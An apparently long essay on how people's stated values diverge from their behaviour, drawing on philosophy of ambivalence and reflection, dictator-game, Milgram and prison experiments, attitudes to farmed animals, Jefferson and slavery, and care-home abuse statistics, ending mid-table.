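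If Velleman is right, Frankfurt's remedy of disowning a feeling can cause the trouble it is supposed to cure. Frankfurt describes people as putting up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against desires they reject. But a single patient, as interpreted by Freud, is poor evidence about what generally makes people ill, and someone can admit to a feeling without endorsing it. The objection is also weaker against Cottingham, who warns against repression and wants people to acknowledge their darker impulses. In the introduction to his collected essays, *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) goes further and denies that there is any one thing called "the self". The self-image that a person takes pride in, for example, differs from whatever connects them to their past.

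Cheshire Calhoun argues that becoming unified can require people to give up commitments they have good reason to keep. She discusses María Lugones, who described being a lesbian in a Hispanic culture that condemned lesbians and a Hispanic woman in a lesbian community that did little to accommodate her culture. Lugones could have ended the conflict by siding with one community, but she would have lost something valuable either way. Some of the immigrant teenagers in Germany, who prized conformity in their ethnic role and independence elsewhere, may have faced a milder version of this conflict. In such cases, the communities may be at fault rather than the person who belongs to both.

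Susan Wolf says she is ambivalent about ambivalence. She objects that Frankfurt pays too little attention to whether the things people love are worth loving. If worth matters, a crook who loves money would be better off with some doubts about that love.

Later defenders of ambivalence deny that it is a fault in the will. Someone torn between a vocation and her family may see good reasons on both sides, and those reasons remain after she has chosen. To become wholehearted, she would have to stop responding to some of them. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. On one reading, his wholeheartedness once he has decided is the most shocking part. But this defence doesn't cover every case, since a man who has ended an affair and gone back to his wife has good reason to get over his mistress.

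These philosophers mostly agree that people have to make decisions and that indecision can do harm. They disagree about whether people should stop feeling conflicted once they have decided. A person can settle a conflict in a way she endorses, and so have integrated values, while still feeling drawn to what she gave up.

### Four candidates for a person's values

Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who, as Rostbøll explains, wants to take a drug but doesn't want to want it. His values could be identified with his present urge or with his considered wish, which conflict. They could also be identified with what he says when answering quickly, or with what he would conclude after long, well-informed reflection. We can imagine an addict, Sam, for whom all four differ.

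| Candidate | What it favours for Sam |
|---|---|
| Present urge | Taking the drug now |
| Quick statement | Cutting down a bit, as he tells a friend who asks |
| Considered statement | Giving up all drugs completely |
| Result of long reflection | Taking a prescribed substitute for years, because being a reliable father matters more to him than being drug-free |

Frankfurt would give Sam's considered wish more authority than his urge. But a wish about a desire is also a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should override the urge. Sam's wish to give up all drugs might come mostly from shame he learned as a child. Quick statements are worse in one respect, because they shift with the wording of a question. But considered statements aren't always reliable either, since the choice-blindness experiment showed that people can give fluent reasons for opinions they never held. The result of long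 reflection seems the most authoritative of the four, but it is the only one that nobody can observe, and the last row of the table is easy to fill in only because Sam is fictional.

### Where long reflection would lead

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully informed and their desires were coherent. He expects that people who met this standard would converge on the same desires, and he points out that argument has helped to settle moral disagreements in the past.

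Sharon Street disagrees, because she thinks reflection can work only with the values a person already has. She imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to torture other people. He knows all the facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning, so further reflection gives him no reason to stop. On this view, people who start with different values may well still disagree after reflection.

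Information corrects some mistakes. Someone about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, will put it down on learning the truth. When a person's values conflict, coherence requires them to give something up but, as with the three contracts, may not determine what. Smith therefore needs something else that moves everyone's values in the same direction. Past agreements are weak evidence that such a thing exists, since the people who reached them may have shared the relevant values from the start.

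Street's imaginary Caligula shows at most that convergence isn't logically guaranteed. Real people have similar bodies and needs, so their values may still converge. Frankfurt lists some things that people generally can't help caring about, such as staying alive, avoiding serious injury and chronic suffering, having some contact with others and not being endlessly bored. But none of these is a concern for other people's welfare, so people could agree on all of them and still disagree about how to treat one another.

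Carlsmith calls the idea that most people would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He points out that people who agree about ordinary cases can disagree completely about extreme ones. For example, a utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness and one who wants only to minimise suffering would both support a hospital, but with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer an empty universe. Their agreement about the hospital is therefore poor evidence that they would agree after following their principles to their logical conclusions.

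He also worries that a single person could reach different results depending on how the reflection went. Suppose a novel contains no false claims or bad logic but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She will be glad she read the novel if her reflection includes it, and glad she avoided it if not. Since she would approve of either procedure afterward, her approval can't show which is better. She could use her present values to choose between them, but she wanted reflection to examine those values.

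Reflection may still rule out many possible values without selecting a single set. Very few plausible kinds of reflection would lead the altruist to spend her life eating bricks, and most would probably lead Sam to reject his present urge, even if they differed on what should replace it.

### Experiments on deliberation

Experiments suggest that deliberation can make people's preferences more orderly, especially when it reveals a conflict, but that it doesn't do so reliably. No experiment can last as long as the reflection philosophers imagine.

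In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke rules they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. This partly answers Grace's question, because it suggests that many people regard such conflicts as mistakes by their own standards. However, a choice between lotteries may be easier to give up than a moral conviction.

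Thinking harder about each case separately seems to help less than considering related statements together. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that telling participants to pause and think did not reduce order or framing effects, but the pause was very short and nothing drew participants' attention to conflicts between their answers. McGuire's students, by contrast, became more consistent after completing a questionnaire that contained logically connected statements.

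Deliberative polls give people much more time. A random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used such polls to test whether deliberation brought people's rankings of options closer to fitting a single shared scale. On taxes, for instance, the scale might run from low to high, and each person would like an option less the further it was from their favourite. Rankings fit such a scale better after deliberation, particularly on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated most effectively.

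However, the participants did not generally agree more about which option was best. Deliberation made their preferences more ordered without making them converge, which is closer to what Street would expect than Smith. But the discussions were short, and participants may have picked up a common way of arranging the options from the briefing material, much as attentive voters learn from political parties which opinions go together.

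Deliberation can also make choices less stable. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Some first had to explain why they liked or disliked each one. They tended to choose different posters from the other students and were less satisfied with their choices a few weeks later. The researchers suggest that people who analyse their reasons focus on whatever is easiest to put into words, which may not be what they care about later. The study was small, and taste in posters may differ from moral judgment, but it gives some reason to doubt that a considered statement is always a better guide to a person's values than a quick one.

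## Experiments on how people treat someone in their power

Unlike the deliberation experiments, the dictator game, which comes from economics, puts one participant at another's mercy. The experimenter gives one person, the dictator, some money and asks how much of it should go to a stranger. The stranger can't refuse the offer or punish a mean one, and usually never learns who made it, so a dictator who cares only about money should give nothing.

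Most dictators give something. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combined 616 versions of the game and found that dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

### Adding an option to take

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested whether this generosity depends on what else the dictator can do. Students at the University of Maryland received $5 each, and the dictators received another $5 that they could share. In some versions, the dictators could also take money from the other person.

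| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gave $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gave $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Took $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both people had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | Took $1.00 |

Some dictators in the second version presumably took the extra dollar because they wanted it. But someone who cares only about how much each person ends up with has no reason to switch from giving to keeping just because taking has become possible. List suggests that the options changed what seemed decent, since keeping everything is the meanest choice when dictators can only give but a moderate one when they can also take.

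Whether people had earned the money also mattered. When both players had spent half an hour sorting letters for a charity, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took. Even when the money was a windfall, no more than half the dictators took the full $5, so most people seem to limit how selfish they are.

Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect in an experiment published in 2008, in which dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Engel's analysis found no clear effect of adding an option to take. But FORRT's *Dictator games* lists a reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014), who objected to how Engel coded those experiments and found a substantial effect.

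### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid finding out whether they are hurting anyone. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) gave dictators two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the other person $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When dictators could see all the payments, 74% chose B.

In another version, dictators knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but not what the other person would get. A coin toss had decided whether the other person's payments were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Dictators could click a button to find out, at no cost, but about half didn't. When the payments were the same as before, only 37% of dictators chose B, counting both those who clicked and those who didn't.

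Once someone had decided not to look, choosing A was sensible, because the stranger could expect $3 from either option. It is harder to explain why a dictator who cared about the stranger would decide not to look. One possible reason is laziness, since revealing the payments took an extra click. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed that difference by having dictators open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The results were much the same, with 78% choosing B when they could see the payments and 22% when they could avoid seeing them, but only 27 people made the decisions.

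The effect is smaller in the research as a whole. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants. Forty percent avoided the information when given the choice, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. The drop was 37 points in the original experiment. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people who chose to find out were 7 points more likely to be generous than people who were told automatically. This suggests that people who look tend to care already, and that some who don't look would have been generous if they had known.

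### Consistent giving

People give quite consistently when only the price of giving changes, although these results suggest that generosity depends on the set-up. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) gave 176 students 8 or 11 problems in which they divided tokens between themselves and a stranger. A token might be worth 3 points if the student kept it and 1 if they gave it away, or the reverse. Each point was worth 10 cents.

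Suppose a student has 40 tokens in each of these two problems. When a token is worth 3 points to her but only 1 to the stranger, she gives away 35, so she gets 15 points and the stranger gets 35. When the rates are reversed, she gives away only 5, so she gets 35 points and the stranger gets 15. Her choices conflict in the same way as Pieter's in the budget test, because in each problem she could have had the other result with about 13 tokens left over.

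Only 18 students contradicted themselves, and only three did so to more than a trivial extent. Among simulated students who chose at random, 78% contradicted themselves in the 8 problems and 95% in the 11. The real students also gave more when giving was cheaper. They passed on an average of 32% of their tokens when each was worth three times as much to the stranger as to themselves, but 20% when each was worth a third as much.

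Forty of the consistent students were selfish and kept every token every time. Another 25 always gave both people equal amounts, and 11 gave tokens to whoever would get more from them. In an extra task for one group, 23% gave up some of their own money to reduce the other person's, apparently out of jealousy or spite.

Andreoni and Miller changed only the prices, while List changed which acts were allowed, so their findings are compatible. Andreoni and Miller themselves say that people's preferences may be orderly within any one set-up and still shift when features such as anonymity or the description of the task change. Their consistent students might therefore have given much less if they could also have taken. The students who priced and chose bets also had preferences that were orderly within a set-up but shifted between set-ups, as we would expect if people partly construct their preferences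 when asked.

A single rule could produce both results. Elif, an invented student, wants to act as a decent person would in any situation. She divides the money equally when an experimenter asks her to share it, but neither gives nor takes any when stealing is also an option. Her rule is as coherent as Marta's rule about colleagues and children. But it protects the stranger less than concern for the stranger's welfare would, because how much Elif gives depends on what seems decent given the options, which someone else may have arranged.

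### Money for the death of a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, studied a more serious harm. They told students in Bonn that each had a healthy young mouse in their care, and showed them a video of mice being gassed. Each student could either save the mouse or receive €10 and let it die. The laboratory that had bred the mice no longer needed them and would have killed them all, but the students learned this only afterwards. The researchers bought and looked after the mice that students saved.

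Of 124 students who decided alone, 46% took the money. In another version, a "seller" with a mouse and a "buyer" could share €20 if they agreed on a price, but the mouse died if they did. Over ten rounds of bargaining, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% of sellers did. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, perhaps because traders share the guilt, see others trading and concentrate on the price.

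Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, object that shoppers usually face a fixed price rather than bargain, so the students who decided alone were in the more typical market. They also point out that about the same share of mice died either way, 46% when students decided alone and 48% when two people bargained. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a mouse died in the bargaining version only if both people agreed. Falk and Szech estimated that only 26% of pairs would have agreed if they had held the same values as the students deciding alone.

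In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) gave a better explanation of the difference. They noticed that the lone students had decided once and the traders ten times. In their own experiment, students in Zurich could accept up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many students were willing to accept 10 francs or less at least once.

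| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining | 42% | 75% |

Bargaining made almost no difference, but repetition made a large one. Part of the increase comes from the counting method, because someone with ten chances to accept a low price is more likely to do so at least once. But when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the figure after ten rounds was still 57% for both groups. Each decision also had only a one-in-ten chance of taking effect, which may have made it easier to choose the money.

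Individual students' prices are more informative than the group averages. Of the 98 students who decided alone ten times, 41 named the same lowest price every time. Another 27 would accept 10 francs in some rounds and preferred the donation in others, although the patient, the surgery and the money stayed the same. Bartling and colleagues suggest that being generous in one round may have made students feel free to be less generous later, but the evidence for such moral licensing is weak. These students may also have had no settled rate for trading money against a stranger's health.

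When Falk and Szech offered another group a rising series of amounts to let a mouse die, 28% still refused at €47.50. Competition in general may slightly reduce moral behaviour. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, ran 45 different experiments on this question and found a small decline overall, but the results varied between designs by more than chance would explain.

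### Orders to hurt a stranger

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram studied people who had power over someone else but were under an authority themselves. He told participants at Yale that they were helping with research on learning. Their task was to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The man was an actor who received no shocks, but he complained, demanded to be let out and eventually stopped responding. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told them to continue.

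In the best-known version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 men (65%) followed instructions to give another person what appeared to be electric shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes many other versions, with very different results.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0% |
| The participant chose the voltage | 3% |
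| Two other "teachers" (actors) refused to go on | 10% |
| The experimenter gave orders by telephone | About 20% |
| The participant had to hold the man's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| The man was in the same room | 40% |
| The participant could hear the man through the wall | 63% |
| Someone else pressed the switch | 93% |

When participants chose the voltage themselves, 38 of the 40 never went above 150 volts. Few participants, then, wanted to hurt the man, but that reluctance affected what they did more in some versions than in others. Each participant took part in only one version, so we can't tell whether the same people would have been the first to refuse in every version.

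*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 44% obeyed to the end. People obeyed less when they were closer to the man they thought they were shocking, when they were further from the experimenter, and when other participants resisted. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) repeated the experiment but stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in the version it copied, so people had not become much more defiant in 45 years.

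Some participants may have seen through the deception. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and another 24% had believed it despite some doubts. The psychologist Gina Perry later found from the recordings and notes in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people to go on, and that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. The 65% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request, although many who believed the shocks were real did obey.

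"Obedience" may also be the wrong word for what participants did. The experimenter ended with the strongest prompt, telling participants that they had no other choice and must go on. In Burger's experiment, nobody who heard that prompt continued. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher infer that participants went on because they thought the research was worthwhile and wanted to help, and stopped when the request became an order. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the participants were in a similar position to the hurried seminarians, who also had an experimenter relying on them.

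### Guards and prisoners

In his 1971 Stanford prison study, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. He planned to run the study for two weeks but ended it after six days because guards were humiliating prisoners and several prisoners were in severe distress. The study seemed to show that power alone could make ordinary people cruel, though even in Zimbardo's account only about a third of the guards were. Others were strict but fair, and a few did favours for the prisoners.

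Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) uses the study's archive to show that the researchers told the guards what kind of atmosphere to create, supplied some of the rules and treated the guards as assistants in the experiment. One of the researchers' assistants also urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. The abuse happened, but the study can't show that it came from the role of guard rather than from the researchers' encouragement.

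In *Rethinking the Psychology of Tyranny*, Reicher and Haslam (2006) describe another mock prison, which they ran with the BBC without giving the guards any such instructions. The guards were uncomfortable with their power and could not agree on how to use it, and the prisoners overthrew them within days. The participants then set up a commune, which soon began to fail, and some of them proposed a harsher regime with themselves in charge. The researchers ended the study early. With only 15 men, who knew they would be on television, the study is weak evidence of how guards usually behave, but it shows that giving people the role isn't always enough to make them cruel.

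### Does power make people less kind?

Many later studies tried to make participants feel powerful without giving them control over anyone. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked some people to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their forehead. Among those who had written about having power, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people less likely to take another person's point of view.

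*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated this experiment at 20 universities and found no effect. This doesn't show that power is harmless, because remembering a moment of power may be a poor substitute for having it, and how someone draws a letter is at best an indirect sign of how they would treat a person in their control.

Experiments with actual authority give more reason for concern. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had business students supervise workers they could not see, without telling them that the workers did not exist. Some supervisors could raise or cut pay and dismiss workers, while others could only try to persuade them. Those with more power gave more orders, thought less of the workers' performance and were less interested in meeting them, even though Kipnis had arranged for all the workers to perform equally well. The experiment was small, but it suggests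 one way power could weaken kindness, since a supervisor who believes that only pressure keeps people working may come to think less of them.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015), leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could increase their own pay by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. They did so more often when they had more followers and more options to choose from. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still affected them over time. Greater power also increased how much leaders could gain by being selfish, so the results may partly reflect stronger temptation rather than a change in what leaders cared about.

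Power may affect people differently depending on what they already value. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power was associated with more selfish behaviour among people for whom being moral was a minor part of their identity, but with less among people for whom it was central. One of their two studies relied on having people write about a memory of power, so it shares the weakness of the forehead experiment.

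People can be more generous to someone with no power than to someone with a little. Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less Power or Powerless?*, used a game in which one person proposed how to split money and the recipient could reject the offer, which shrank both people's shares. The less a rejection reduced the proposer's share, the less power the recipient had. Offers fell as the recipient's power fell, but rose again when the recipient had none. They found that people facing a powerless recipient stopped treating the offer as a bargain and felt responsible for the other person. Recipients did not expect this, and preferred having a little power to having none.

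## How people have treated animals and dependent humans

Like the recipient in a dictator game, farm animals have no power over how they are treated, and most of them live in conditions that the public says it rejects. The stakes in how people have treated animals, slaves and other dependents are far higher than in any experiment. But people were not randomly assigned to be farmers, slaveholders or nurses, so the historical record is much better evidence of what they did than of why they did it.

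### Farmed animals

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The total rose by 1.85% while the human population grew by 0.87%. The number of fish killed is less certain because governments count fish by weight. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* gives two estimates of the farmed fish killed each year, 77 billion and 124 billion.

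Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that about 74% of farmed land animals worldwide and 99% of livestock in the United States are in factory farms. The global figure is rough because it relies partly on assumptions that nobody has clearly documented. The US figure is more reliable, but it is based on how many animals a farm confines for at least 45 days a year and does not measure how much space each animal has.

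Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026) compares a survey of about 1,000 British adults with estimates of how common some practices are in Britain.

| Practice | Called it unacceptable | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping pigs for weeks in cages where they can't turn around | 96% | About 60% of sows |
| Keeping hens in cages about the size of a sheet of A4 paper | 94% | About 23% of hens live in slightly roomier cages |
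| Gassing or grinding newborn male chicks | 85% | About 99% of male chicks in the egg industry |

Americans gave similar answers in Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, where 85% rejected small cages for hens. Yet about 90% of British adults eat meat or fish, and many more ethics professors condemn eating mammals than avoid it.

Ignorance accounts for part of this gap. Most American consumers think the meat they buy comes from animals that lived in good conditions. A shopper who believes this isn't knowingly acting against her values. But the belief is convenient, and she may prefer not to check it, like the players in dictator games who chose not to learn how their decisions affected the other player.

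### The meat paradox

The meat paradox is psychologists' term for caring about animals while eating them. One explanation is that people ease their discomfort by believing that the animals they eat have lesser mental capacities. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 959 meat-eaters by repeating two experiments from 2012 by Brock Bastian and colleagues.

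In one study, participants saw a cow and a lamb and read that one would move to another paddock to eat grass, while the other would go to an abattoir and then to supermarkets as meat. They rated each animal's capacity for pain, fear, joy, planning and other mental states from 1 to 7. The animal going to the paddock averaged 4.81 and the one going to the abattoir 4.66. Each animal's fate was assigned at random, so the description very probably caused the difference. But the difference was only 0.15 points, and participants still credited the animal going to the abattoir with nearly as much of a mind as the other. Seeing less of a mind in animals raised for meat can therefore hardly be the main thing that makes people comfortable eating them.

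In the other experiment, participants rated 32 animals, from houseflies to gorillas. They were less willing to eat the animals in which they saw more mind, with a correlation of −.45 across the animals. But meat-eaters who saw more mind in animals generally were hardly less willing to eat them, with a correlation of only −.06 across people.

A third experiment by Bastian's group was the only one of the three to involve a meal. People attributed less mental capacity to food animals when they expected to eat meat soon, but Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat this experiment. *Animals Like Us* describes a similar study by Loughnan and colleagues, in which eating meat led people to give animals lower moral standing and, indirectly, to see them as less capable of feeling pain.

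If people do play down animals' minds for this reason, they probably care whether they harm animals. Someone who saw nothing wrong with hurting a cow would have no need to think less of its mind. Like the students who flipped Batson's coin and then ignored the result, meat-eaters may keep their moral standard, but change their view of animals' minds.

### Speciesism

*Speciesism in everyday language* defines speciesism as treating a being worse or giving it less moral standing because of its species. It distinguishes between favouring humans over other animals and favouring pets over other animals.

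People can favour humans over animals and still be consistent. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that adults gave humans more protection even when the animal had greater mental capacities, and even when the human could no longer suffer. Although people often say that humans matter more because they are more intelligent, many seem to favour humans because they are human, and a person can apply that principle in every case.

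Treating dogs and pigs differently is harder to defend. A woman who says that dogs deserve protection because they are clever and can suffer should say the same of pigs. If she says that dogs matter because they live with us, her rule is coherent, but it protects animals outside the home only if someone else chooses to care about them.

Children may draw these lines less sharply than adults. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper on children who become vegetarian on their own initiative, cites five studies in which children were generally less speciesist than adults. In one, by Wilks and colleagues, children aged five to nine often chose to save several dogs rather than one person, while almost all adults chose to save the person even when the alternative was saving a hundred dogs. This suggests that people learn part of the adult ranking as they grow up. However, *Reasoning to Justify Eating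 Animals Varies With Age* found that adolescents were more speciesist than children but adults were not clearly different from children, so the trend may not be steady.

### Banning slaughterhouses

In 2017, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, reported that 47% of US adults with an opinion supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Only about 1% of Americans are vegetarian, and 97% of respondents to the same survey agreed that eating meat is a personal choice. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes several attempts to find out what the respondents who supported a ban meant.

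| Survey | What respondents did | Supported a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Norwood and Murray, 2018 | Agreed or disagreed with one sentence | 47% |
| The same survey | Also said they had known that there would be no meat without slaughterhouses | 34% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | Read an argument for each side | 20% |
| The same survey | Read the arguments and explained their answer | 8% |
| Rethink Priorities, larger survey, 2022 | Read the arguments and explained their answer | 16% |

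The second row probably overstates informed support, because people could avoid embarrassment by saying they had understood the question. Having to explain an answer may not have reduced support, since the margins of error around 20% and 8% overlap. The argument against the ban also included the claim that current practices are humane, which many respondents would have doubted if they had seen a list of those practices. Even so, support in the larger survey was a third of the original figure, and 68% of respondents opposed the ban.

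Rethink Priorities suggests that some people who agreed with the original statement were expressing disapproval of how farms treat animals rather than asking for a ban. That would fit the other surveys, in which people object strongly to cages and mutilation. It would also mean that the contradiction between eating meat and wanting to ban slaughterhouses comes mostly from how the question was worded.

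### Voting against cages and buying the eggs

A referendum is a better test than a survey because the result is binding. In November 2018, about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) reports that only 14% of the eggs people bought were cage-free. Unless voters shop very differently from everyone else, at least about half of them voted to ban eggs they were buying.

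Economists have several explanations for this. Vukina and colleagues argue that the same preferences can lead a shopper to buy caged eggs and support a ban on them, because her choice in the store changes only her own purchase, while a ban changes everyone's. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1.50 more per dozen, and Dana would pay 1 cent to prevent the production of a dozen caged eggs. She buys the caged eggs because switching would cost her $1.50 for a benefit she values at 1 cent. If 100,000 other people also buy a dozen caged eggs, a ban would prevent the production of 100,001 dozen. She would value that at about $1,000, and it would cost her the same $1.50.

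In general, suppose she would pay *λ* to prevent one dozen caged eggs, cage-free eggs cost *d* more per dozen, and *N* other people buy caged eggs. She buys cage-free when *λ* > *d* but supports a ban when *λ*(1 + *N*) > *d*. When *N* is large, almost anyone who cares about hens at all should vote for the ban.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that Dana values 100,001 dozen 100,001 times as much as one dozen. She doesn't if she is as insensitive to scope as the people asked about birds in oil ponds. The argument still works, though, if she values the ban at more than $1.50. Voting also lets people express concern while giving up little, since a single ballot almost never decides the result.

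Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, estimated how much the ban was worth to voters by comparing results in precincts where it would raise prices by different amounts. The estimate was about $20 per person a year, including about $17 for the public benefit rather than for the eggs people ate themselves. These figures suggest that Californians have a modest concern for hens.

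Mistaken beliefs may also help explain why people would vote to ban products they buy. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) studied this by having people choose between real snacks, some made with eggs from caged hens. According to Vukina and colleagues, some people wrongly thought they were already buying cage-free, and some went along with what others did. The experiment did not support the public-benefit explanation, so the reason for the gap remains an open question.

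Woolley found that the share of American households buying no meat in a given month rose from about 5.0% in 2004 to 6.2% at the end of 2019. The increase may be partly due to people buying fewer groceries, and it partly reversed during the pandemic.

### Pets, cruelty laws and protected species

The same societies also treat some animals very well. Animal cruelty is a felony in every US state, often with a sentence of one to ten years, though Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that these laws typically exempt farm animals. The US House of Representatives passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973 by 355 votes to 4. Five years later, the Supreme Court used it to halt a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam the following year. The Act protects animals only when their species is at risk, so it does not cover chickens.

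Americans keep roughly 160 million dogs and cats, while the country's factory farms raised just over 10 billion animals in 2022, about 60 for each of those pets. Americans spend around $150 billion a year on their pets. Efforts to reduce harm on factory farms have about $400 million worldwide, which is less than half a cent for each land animal slaughtered in a year. Most of the world's farmland is used for livestock (Our World in Data, 2026).

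Some people spend thousands of dollars on an operation for an old dog with no financial return, so these figures don't prove that affection for animals is shallow. But this kindness mostly goes to animals that people have chosen to live with, and it has done little to protect other animals when meat or money was at stake, as in the mouse experiment.

### Slavery and abolition

People have also treated other humans as property while professing principles that condemned it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, and in his draft of the Declaration of Independence he called the slave trade a "cruel war against human nature itself". In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he described slavery as "the most unremitting despotism". He enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. He freed two of them while he lived and five in his will, and his heirs sold about 130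 others to pay his debts.

Of the four explanations for a gap between stated values and conduct, the easiest to rule out is that Jefferson never applied the value to slavery, since he wrote about slavery for fifty years. Insincerity doesn't fit well either, because in 1784 he proposed banning slavery from the western territories after 1800, and as president he signed the law that ended the legal import of slaves. These measures would have required little personal sacrifice, so they resemble a vote to ban cages for hens by someone who still buys eggs from caged hens.

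Thomas Jefferson's letters suggest that he held competing values. In 1820 he wrote that with slavery "justice is in one scale, and self-preservation in the other", because he feared that freed slaves and their former owners could not live together in peace. He also had debts and expensive tastes. In another letter that year, he wrote that a woman who had a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm.

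He also wrote in the *Notes* that he suspected Black people were intellectually inferior to white people. This belief may have eased the conflict, much as meat-eaters seem to ease theirs, but the text doesn't show whether he adopted it for that reason or had grown up with it.

The choices of Jefferson's neighbour Edward Coles show that Jefferson's situation didn't force him to act as he did. In 1814 Coles, a young Virginian who had inherited slaves, asked Jefferson to speak out for emancipation. Jefferson replied that he was too old and urged Coles to stay in Virginia and look after his slaves. Coles instead took them to Illinois and freed them in 1819. But he was much less in debt than Jefferson, so the comparison doesn't isolate a difference in values.

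Opponents of slavery made good use of such inconsistencies. Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, sued for her freedom in 1781 after hearing that the new state constitution declared all men free and equal, and a jury freed her. Two years later, the state's chief justice told another jury that slavery was incompatible with the constitution, and the 1790 census recorded no slaves in Massachusetts. Quakers had argued since 1688 that slavery broke the rule of treating others as you would want to be treated. In 1776, their main assembly in Philadelphia decided to expel members who refused to free their slaves.

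Appeals to consistency can also backfire. If a man believes in equality and owns slaves, he can become consistent by giving up either the belief or the slaves. Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, held a more consistent view than Jefferson, but a worse one. He said in 1861 that the founders had been wrong about racial equality and that the new government rested on the opposite idea.

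It is hard to say how much such arguments contributed to abolition. They succeeded early in Massachusetts, where few people's income depended on slavery. Abolition took an uprising by the slaves in Haiti, a civil war in the American South, and, in the British colonies, £20 million in compensation to the owners.

A change in public opinion over several generations does not show that many individuals changed their minds, since younger people with different values may have replaced older ones. Letters and court records can show what one person said they believed and what they did over decades, which no laboratory study can do. But people who left such records were unusual, and most enslaved people had no chance to leave any.

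### Care homes

Care homes are a fairer test of ordinary goodwill than slavery, because they are supposed to serve the people who depend on them, while slavery was built for the owners' benefit. *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) combined nine studies from six countries.

| Type of abuse in the past year | Staff who admitted it | Residents who reported it |
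|---|---|---|
| Any | 64% (53 to 74%) | Too few studies |
| Psychological | 33% (16 to 55%) | 33% (6 to 79%) |
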